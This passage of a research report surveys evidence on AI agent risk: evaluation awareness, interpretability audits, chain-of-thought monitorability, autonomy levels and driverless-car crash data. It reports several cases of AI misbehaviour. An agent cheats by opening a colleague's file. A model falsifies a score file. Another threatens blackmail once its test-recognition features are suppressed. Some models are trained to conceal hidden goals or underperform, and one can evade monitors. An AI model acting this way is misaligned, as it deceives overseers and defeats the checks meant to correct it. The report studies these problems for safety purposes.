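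The supplier-payment agent discussed earlier made a harmful payment on 0.1% of its 10,000 invoices a year. If testers had tried it on 100 invoices and found no harmful payments, they could have ruled out only rates above about 3%, or 300 harmful payments a year. They would have needed around 3,000 invoices without a harmful payment to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1%.

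Larger samples help only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Testers who repeat one scenario 3,000 times learn a lot about that scenario but almost nothing about others. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, are more varied but still cover a tiny part of what people ask agents to do. The rule also assumes that the model behaves the same way after the test as during it.

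### Models that recognise a test

That last assumption can fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the results may understate how often it misbehaves. In one OpenAI training run, measured evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra system card that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

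How much this distorts a result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the testers will observe a rate of 7.9%, a mild underestimate. If it recognises 95%, they will observe 0.5% and might approve a model whose true rate is 20 times higher. Tests of the most serious behaviour may be the easiest to recognise, because few ordinary jobs give an agent both a motive and an opportunity to attack a stranger's computer.

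Phan and colleagues found that agents did not cheat less in runs where they expressed suspicion that someone was testing their honesty. In one case, Claude Opus 5 stated that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs because copying them would misrepresent its abilities. Its next action was to open the file.

This is reassuring evidence about these particular tests, but suspicion of being tested could still have distorted the results. Models may be suspicious more often in the scenarios that most strongly tempt them to misbehave, which would hide any tendency to behave better when suspicious. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. A better experiment would vary only the clues that give a test away.

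Evaluation awareness mostly makes models look safer than they are, but other features of staged tests can make them look less safe. Testers deliberately create temptations that may be rare in practice, and a model might treat an implausible situation as a game or a story. Some agents have broken into real organisations' systems, so the behaviour also occurs outside simulations, but we cannot infer from those cases whether a rate of 29.2% in a simulation means 20%, 2% or 0.02% in use.

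### The quality of the evidence

In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a systematic assessment of how far such evidence can be trusted. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three co-authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

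Six properties were rated "weakly plausible", the highest rating any property received. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because two studies disagreed, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was rated "weakly implausible". No study had high external validity, which is the extent to which results hold outside the test conditions. The ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence rather than probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "unlikely".

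The ratings depend partly on how strict the scoring is. With stricter scoring, strategic deception was the only property that remained "weakly plausible", because it had the broadest evidence. With more generous scoring, deception and agency (the ability to plan and pursue goals independently) rose to "highly plausible". Situational awareness went from "highly implausible" under strict scoring to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring, so a regulator would be unwise to base a rule on its rating.

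The assessment also covers only models released up to mid-2025. Its conclusion about situational awareness now looks particularly dated, since some of the agents in CheatBench remarked that they might be in a test. But the assessment includes studies partly because they were influential, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. This bias would make the evidence look stronger than it is, yet the assessment still rated it only "weakly plausible".

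The newer tests improve on some of the older ones. AISI has used the live internet, OpenAI has used tasks from its own daily work, and CheatBench covers ten kinds of work and defines cheating for each. None of them compares how often a model misbehaves in the test with the harm it later causes in use, which is the comparison an insurer needs most.

For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to check laboratory results against real-world ones. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers cannot responsibly let a model try to escape human control in the real world. If a regulator demanded highly realistic evidence before acting on these properties, careful researchers could not supply it.

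## Experiments on opacity and interpretability

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use, so evaluators have reason to examine its inner workings or its explanations as well as its behaviour. How well this works depends partly on why the system is opaque. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or government secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people concerned, and the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms.

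Suppose a university ranks its applicants by computer. If it uses a simple but secret formula, it can end the opacity by publishing the formula. Applicants who can't read the formula need someone to explain it. But if the university uses a neural network with billions of parameters, publishing them would help almost nobody, because even specialists couldn't work out why one applicant ranked above another. Each source of opacity has its own remedy (disclosure, expert help or interpretability research), and researchers have tested these in very different ways.

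### Seeing how a model works

To test whether transparency helps people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave participants the same model and varied how much of it they could see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports their four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the model's help.

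The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment, such as its floor area, by a fixed number and adds the results. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the numbers inside the model, two saw only its predictions, and one had no model. Within each pair, one group's model used two features and the other's used eight. All four groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

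Participants who could see the inner workings of a two-feature model that priced apartments were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see its workings corrected these errors less than participants who couldn't.

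The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and gave much the same results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model's, and those with the transparent model became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of the transparent model almost disappeared. Without the note, people had apparently overlooked the odd layout because they were busy studying the model's numbers.

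These results are evidence against the idea that people catch more errors simply because they can see how a model works. They don't refute Rudin's case for simple models in criminal justice, since a defendant checking her own record knows the facts and has far more at stake than someone earning $2.50 for an online task. For a company whose staff review hundreds of routine decisions, warning them about unusual cases may be more useful than showing them how the model works, and probably cheaper.

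### Explanations and trust

Many systems are too complex to show in full, so developers add an explanation of each recommendation instead. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People helped by the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

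Explanations that make people accept more of a system's advice, whether right or wrong, can raise accuracy and still let more errors through. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a system's advice, and explanations raise their acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points. If the system is right 90 times, people accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. If it is right 60 times, they accept six more right answers and four more wrong ones. Accuracy rises in both cases, but so does the number of uncaught system errors. If one uncaught error does more harm than nine correct answers do good, as might happen with drug doses, the explanations do net harm even in the first case.

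This could also explain why, as Bansal and colleagues noticed, earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI system alone outperformed both people alone and human-AI teams. In that situation, anything that makes people defer to the AI more will improve their scores.

Research on human–AI teams in general gives little reason to expect people to know when to defer to the AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams gained when the people were better than the AI system. They lost when the system was better, probably because people overruled good advice too often.

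Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| Comparison | 2024 review, mostly older AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

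If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.53 means that the average team did better than about 70% of people working alone. The shortfall against the better performer has persisted with language models and other generative systems, but it is the less certain of the two results because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20.

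The update is more favourable to explanations than Bansal and colleagues were. Human-AI teams gained more over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But they also gained more where the AI outperformed the people, and in those cases deferring to the AI more often would by itself raise the team's score. The comparison measures team performance, not whether people caught the AI's mistakes, so the update and Bansal and colleagues could both be right.

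Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result about explanations as exploratory. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, which suggests that a company might gain more from deciding who does what than from adding explanations.

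### What interpretability tools read out of a model

An office worker using a language model can read only what it displays, but a specialist with access to its internals can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The model processes text in a series of stages called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to translate these activations into something a person can understand.

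A recent example is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at Anthropic. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. It takes two steps:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h(layer)))

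h(layer) is the list of numbers at the layer under study, and h(final) is the list at the last layer. J measures how a small change in h(layer) changes h(final), averaged over 1,000 prompts. Without the averaging, the lens would mix up the model's general tendency to use a word with the details of one conversation. W is the model's table for turning the last layer's numbers into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The researcher then reads the words with the highest proportions.

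In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The change in answer shows that the model used the pattern to reach its answer, whereas the word's appearance in the lens could have been a by-product.

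The lens has also shown signs of misconduct. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. While it typed the false figures, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In another model, which researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where the output looked normal.

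In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario that had led earlier models to do so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppressing the patterns could also disrupt the model in other ways, so the experiment does not show how it would behave in a real office.

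These are striking individual cases, but an auditor would also need to know how often the lens misses misconduct or raises a false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and Anthropic says the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Outsiders can try the lens because Anthropic released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

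### Blind audits

A fairer test of such tools is to hide a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 auditing game, auditors with access only to models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

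Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and nobody can repeat the exercise with auditors who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

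| Tools available to the auditing agent | Requires access to the model's internals | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches in which the auditor supplies an answer's opening words | No | 51.6% |
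| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all relied on prompting the model rather than examining its internals. With each tool, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the auditing agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The attempt to induce honesty backfired partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false confessions.

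Tools that read a model's internals helped with some models. One group had learned its hidden behaviour from documents describing it, and had then received fairly simple training not to confess. For that group, the average audit success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with internal tools. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the same tools made the auditing agent slightly worse. In the hardest group, audits succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A failed audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, especially if someone has trained the model to conceal it.

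The auditing agent sometimes failed to make use of useful evidence from its tools. In audits of a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A more capable one might do better with the same tools, so the success rates partly reflect the agent's skill.

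*How to train your model organism* (2026) points to another weakness of audits that work from the outside, which is that they are best at finding biases a model mentions. An AI auditor examined 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical tasks. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the audit succeeded, with a correlation of 0.79. A hospital might have noticed many of the biases that models mentioned without the audit.

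Real models may be even harder to examine, because nobody planted their faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to prompts taken mostly from real conversations. One model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match how it used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

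They then asked an AI agent to predict whether edits of this kind would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three interpretability tools, which did not include the J-lens, than by reading the conversation alone. Similar tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies, so success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom the link between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

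### When a model's explanation is false

The simplest way to learn why a model did something is to ask it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether the answer is true, using 720 small models built for the purpose. Each model made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, one might say yes when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models explained their real rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule based on entirely different facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict the others.

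When the model's explanations were true, asking it worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When they were false or missing, the best tools improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. These tools measured how much a small change in each input would shift the decision. Several other tools, including some that auditors commonly use, did not reliably help.

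The paper also derives a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

Gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

I is the information the tool provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the earlier decisions and the explanation provide. If I is 0.02, the gain can't exceed √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero, so the tool adds nothing. Internal tools are therefore most valuable for models whose explanations an auditor can't trust, though the gains so far are small even for those models.

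A false explanation of how a model reached its answer can still help someone check that answer. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that clause 14 of her lease lets her leave early. She can read the clause, and if it does, the advice is sound however the model reached it. But suppose a hiring system lists a missing qualification as the reason for marking an applicant down, when the real reason was her age. The qualification may in fact be missing, so checking it would only make the decision look fair to the employer. An unfaithful explanation reduces risk when it contains facts that show whether the output is right. When the concern is how the system decides, an unfaithful explanation is likely to increase risk, because people accept explained advice more readily whether or not it is correct.

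### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use automated monitors to scan this text for signs of misconduct, which is far easier than interpreting activations. But the text may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes when they remove the hint, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint, the reasoning was unfaithful.

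Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a consistent pattern of such contradictions suggests that an unstated factor determines the answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely so. Karvonen and colleagues also found natural cases in which the visible reasoning did not reveal the cause of a model's behaviour.

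No single percentage describes how faithful a model is, because faithfulness also varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies. Results on planted hints can also overstate faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that produced a gain of 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on more general questions.

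*Lie to Me* also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misconduct from the reasoning. Every step a model writes down may be genuine, but a monitor will miss the problem if the model leaves out the important step. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its reasoning reveals this in 60 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 940 runs that look clean, 40 (4.3%) are not. If the reasoning reveals only 20 of the 100, then 80 of the 980 clean-looking runs (8.2%) are bad. In the second case, a clean record barely reduces the original 10% risk, although any admission the monitor finds is as informative as before.

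Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to evade them, so it is stronger evidence that the model can do this than that it is inclined to.

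Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent set by a design choice in Astra. They feared that other developers would copy it and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. This forecast is plausible if such designs are cheaper to run, because a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable would then be at a disadvantage.

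### What developers disclose

Opacity from secrecy is the easiest kind to measure, because anyone can check what a company has published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual project led by Stanford University, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, risk mitigation and the use of their models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reported an average score of 58 for 14 companies in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average of 40 for 13 companies in December 2025. Companies revealed least about their training data and the computing power used for training.

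Part of this fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added criteria and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These three newcomers can't explain the whole drop. Stanford University (2025) grouped the companies into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. Even if all three newcomers had scored 15, the other ten would have averaged 47.5, well below 58. Meta, which was in both editions, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The stricter criteria could still explain some of the declines at individual companies.

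Differences in openness between companies also seem to reflect who their customers are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that developers selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more open, and IBM had the highest score. Business customers may insist on documents that the public never asks for. If so, a regulator could reduce this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure, without waiting for progress in interpretability.

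A high score on the index shows that a developer publishes a lot, not that its models are safe or that anyone understands their inner workings. Secretive developers might also be careless, so a low score could predict harm even if secrecy does not cause it. But a company may keep its training data secret to protect its business or avoid lawsuits, and the index includes no comparison of scores with incidents.

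### Whether opacity predicts harm

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave every group the same predictions, so their experiments could test how people respond to a model's opacity, but not whether opaque models make more mistakes. The results are compatible with London's argument that a model can be opaque and accurate. Greater transparency didn't reliably help people catch errors, so an auditor should not assume that an explanation feature makes a product safer without testing it on the people who will use it.

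The evidence that opacity weakens other indicators is stronger, and GPT-6 Astra is a good example. Its reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation and worse in AISI's. Two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

Opacity may have affected OpenAI's result, which depends on how many flags each model received. If both models had misbehaved 100 times and the monitors had caught 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags, roughly what OpenAI found, without being any safer. If the monitors relied on the models' written reasoning, some of Astra's apparent improvement could have come from the monitors missing more of its violations. To rule this out, testers would have to count harmful actions directly, for example by checking which files an agent changed.

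An insurer comparing two models with equally good test results therefore has more reason to doubt the results of the one whose reasoning is harder to read. It could ask for a larger sample of that model's actions or a wider margin for error without assuming that the model is more likely to cause harm.

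## Records of systems in use: autonomy and hallucination

Once a system is on the market, an insurer can use records of its use as well as test results. Developers log what their agents do, car companies report crashes, and judges describe the false citations they find in court filings. These records cover real use, which laboratory tests don't fully reproduce. But users are not assigned to systems at random, so two systems' records may differ because people gave them different work.

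### Five levels of autonomy

Testing whether autonomy is associated with harm requires a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues rank agents on five levels, according to the role left to the user. They apply each level to the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
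| 1 | Operator | The user, who asks for help with single steps, such as summarising a source | The user directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both, dividing the tasks between them | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences along the way | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which stops only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve or refuse, or supply a password |
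| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | Read the activity log, or use an emergency off switch |

The model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at every level of autonomy. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. If they are right, an auditor can't work out a system's level of autonomy from a capability score.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, instead treat autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which describes its ability rather than its permissions.

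Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy also blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. Testers would first run the agent with no help, then add help until it reached a pass mark. The less help it needed, the higher its autonomy level. But how much help an agent needs depends heavily on how capable it is, so the test partly measures capability, which the definition leaves out.

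The line between levels 4 and 5 depends on the user as well as the settings. Feng and colleagues warn that bored users may approve actions without reading them. In their example, one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a person's approval to do so. If the person always approves with a single click, the two agents are about equally risky, although a safety policy might treat only one of them as dangerous.

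### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account so far of what users do with these settings. The company analysed sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents its customers had built on its models. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026.

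Half of Claude Code's runs end within about 45 seconds, when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The growth is among the very longest runs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

That rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. This supports the claim that autonomy is partly a choice, because the same model ran for longer as people gave it more freedom. However, the product was also improving daily and users were bringing different tasks, which could also explain some of the rise.

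By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

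This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted. The logs don't show whether a user who doesn't interrupt is watching and satisfied or is away.

Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions could prevent mistakes if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic did not establish whether they do.

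In the sample of customers' agents, 80% of tool calls seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in a sample of a million. The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because an AI model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't.

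Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws. If mistakes are harder to spot in complex work, checking would have been most useful there.

Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each action from 1 to 10, and most actions scored near the bottom. But the ratings are guesses about what could go wrong, and Anthropic has no record of what did. It could not tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated. Several of the riskiest groups of actions, including one in which agents hid stolen access keys behind apparently normal software features, were probably security tests. The study is therefore good evidence of how much freedom people give agents, but not of whether that freedom led to harm.

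Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows that such data are easy to misread. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions it covers, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user was an expert in the task's subject, and about five when the user was a novice.

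Experts also succeeded more often. By the study's strictest measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level and above succeeded in 28% to 33%. Better instructions from people who know their subject probably explain this more than the agent's longer chains of independent action do, since good instructions can both lengthen the chains and improve the results. Novices given the same settings as experts should therefore not be expected to succeed as often.

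### What agent makers disclose

Usage logs come from one company, whereas *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public information about 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. It classifies them by the five levels of autonomy. Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini were mostly at levels 1 to 3. Agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5, and some offered no way to steer a task once it had started.

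Agents that businesses build on commercial platforms operated at level 1 or 2 of autonomy while an employee was setting them up. Once in use, many ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming e-mail or a change in a database. An auditor who saw such an agent only in a demonstration, with an employee at the keyboard, would record far too low a level.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could run on their own but had no documented stop option. Some business platforms only allowed users to stop every agent at once, which a manager may hesitate to do if one agent is misbehaving while others are serving customers. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, but only four of the 30 had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

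These figures are based on documents, and a control may exist without being documented. The researchers did not test the agents. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantial comments.

The index gives only weak evidence that more autonomous agents have more incidents. Eight of the 30 agents had known security incidents or reported concerns, and Staufer and colleagues say these were concentrated in browser agents, the group with the most autonomy. But browser agents also read web pages that anyone can write, which would expose them to hidden instructions even if they asked for approval at every step.

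### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars provide much better evidence about outcomes. Companies in the United States have to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Researchers can therefore calculate crashes per mile and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same cities.

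Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have published two peer-reviewed studies comparing the company's cars with a human benchmark, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. In the first, over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the second study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

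Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. (The totals come from Waymo's rates per mile.)

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
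| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark. The size of this reduction depends on the estimate for human drivers as well as on Waymo's own record, so it is less certain than Waymo implied in a September post that called the data "unequivocal".

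NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction in crashes in which an airbag inflated was 82%, with no adjustment.

The benchmark also explains much of the difference between cities. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. Its cars had fairly similar rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, while the estimates for human drivers were 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo deliberately weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which accounts for part of this gap. An error in those weights would change the result, but only a very large one would remove an 82% reduction.

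The comparison also supports a narrower claim than "machines drive better than people". The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and analysts caution, according to Quartz (2026), that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven.

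Even with these limits, the evidence shows that more autonomy does not always mean more harm. These cars have nobody at the wheel, and they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

Crash records don't show that removing the driver makes a car safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco, including minor crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, fewer than human-driven Ubers or automated test cars with a person supervising. Driverless cars from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 58.6 and 63.9 under the company's two permits, more than the Ubers or the supervised test cars. The distances were short, about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the gap is wide. Both companies had removed the driver, so the level of autonomy doesn't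 explain the difference. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

### What crash reports can't show without mileage

Most automated systems have no published mileage, only crash reports. These reports can show what kinds of crash a system has but not how often it crashes, and the mix of types is easy to misread.

Waymo's data show that a type of crash can make up a larger share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' even when it happens less often per mile. Crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 182), compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Yet Waymo's cars have about half as many of these crashes per mile as expected from human drivers. The share is high because other types of crash fell even further. Someone with only the crash reports might wrongly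 conclude that driverless cars are unusually prone to these crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, which lets it cover every company that reports, and it states that this comparison does not measure rates.

Crash records for partly automated cars are harder to interpret. These cars' systems steer and keep a safe distance, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's first summary of crashes involving such systems, published in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. This does not show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because NHTSA did not have the miles driven with each system switched on. Tesla had a very large number of equipped cars on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains.

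### Whether half-automation is worse than either extreme

Crash reports can still show how a crash happened. In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, one of these partly automated systems. In 211 of the crashes it analysed, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The system failed to respond to something in its path, and the driver, who was supposed to catch the failure, did not.

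Psychologists had documented this weakness long before. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, routine performance improved and people's workload fell, but people became less aware of what was happening and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions.

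An agent at level 4 is beyond that point, because it chooses its actions and a person only approves some of them. The experiments predate such agents, and their participants mostly operated simulated control systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism probably still applies, since it depends on people losing track of work they no longer do themselves.

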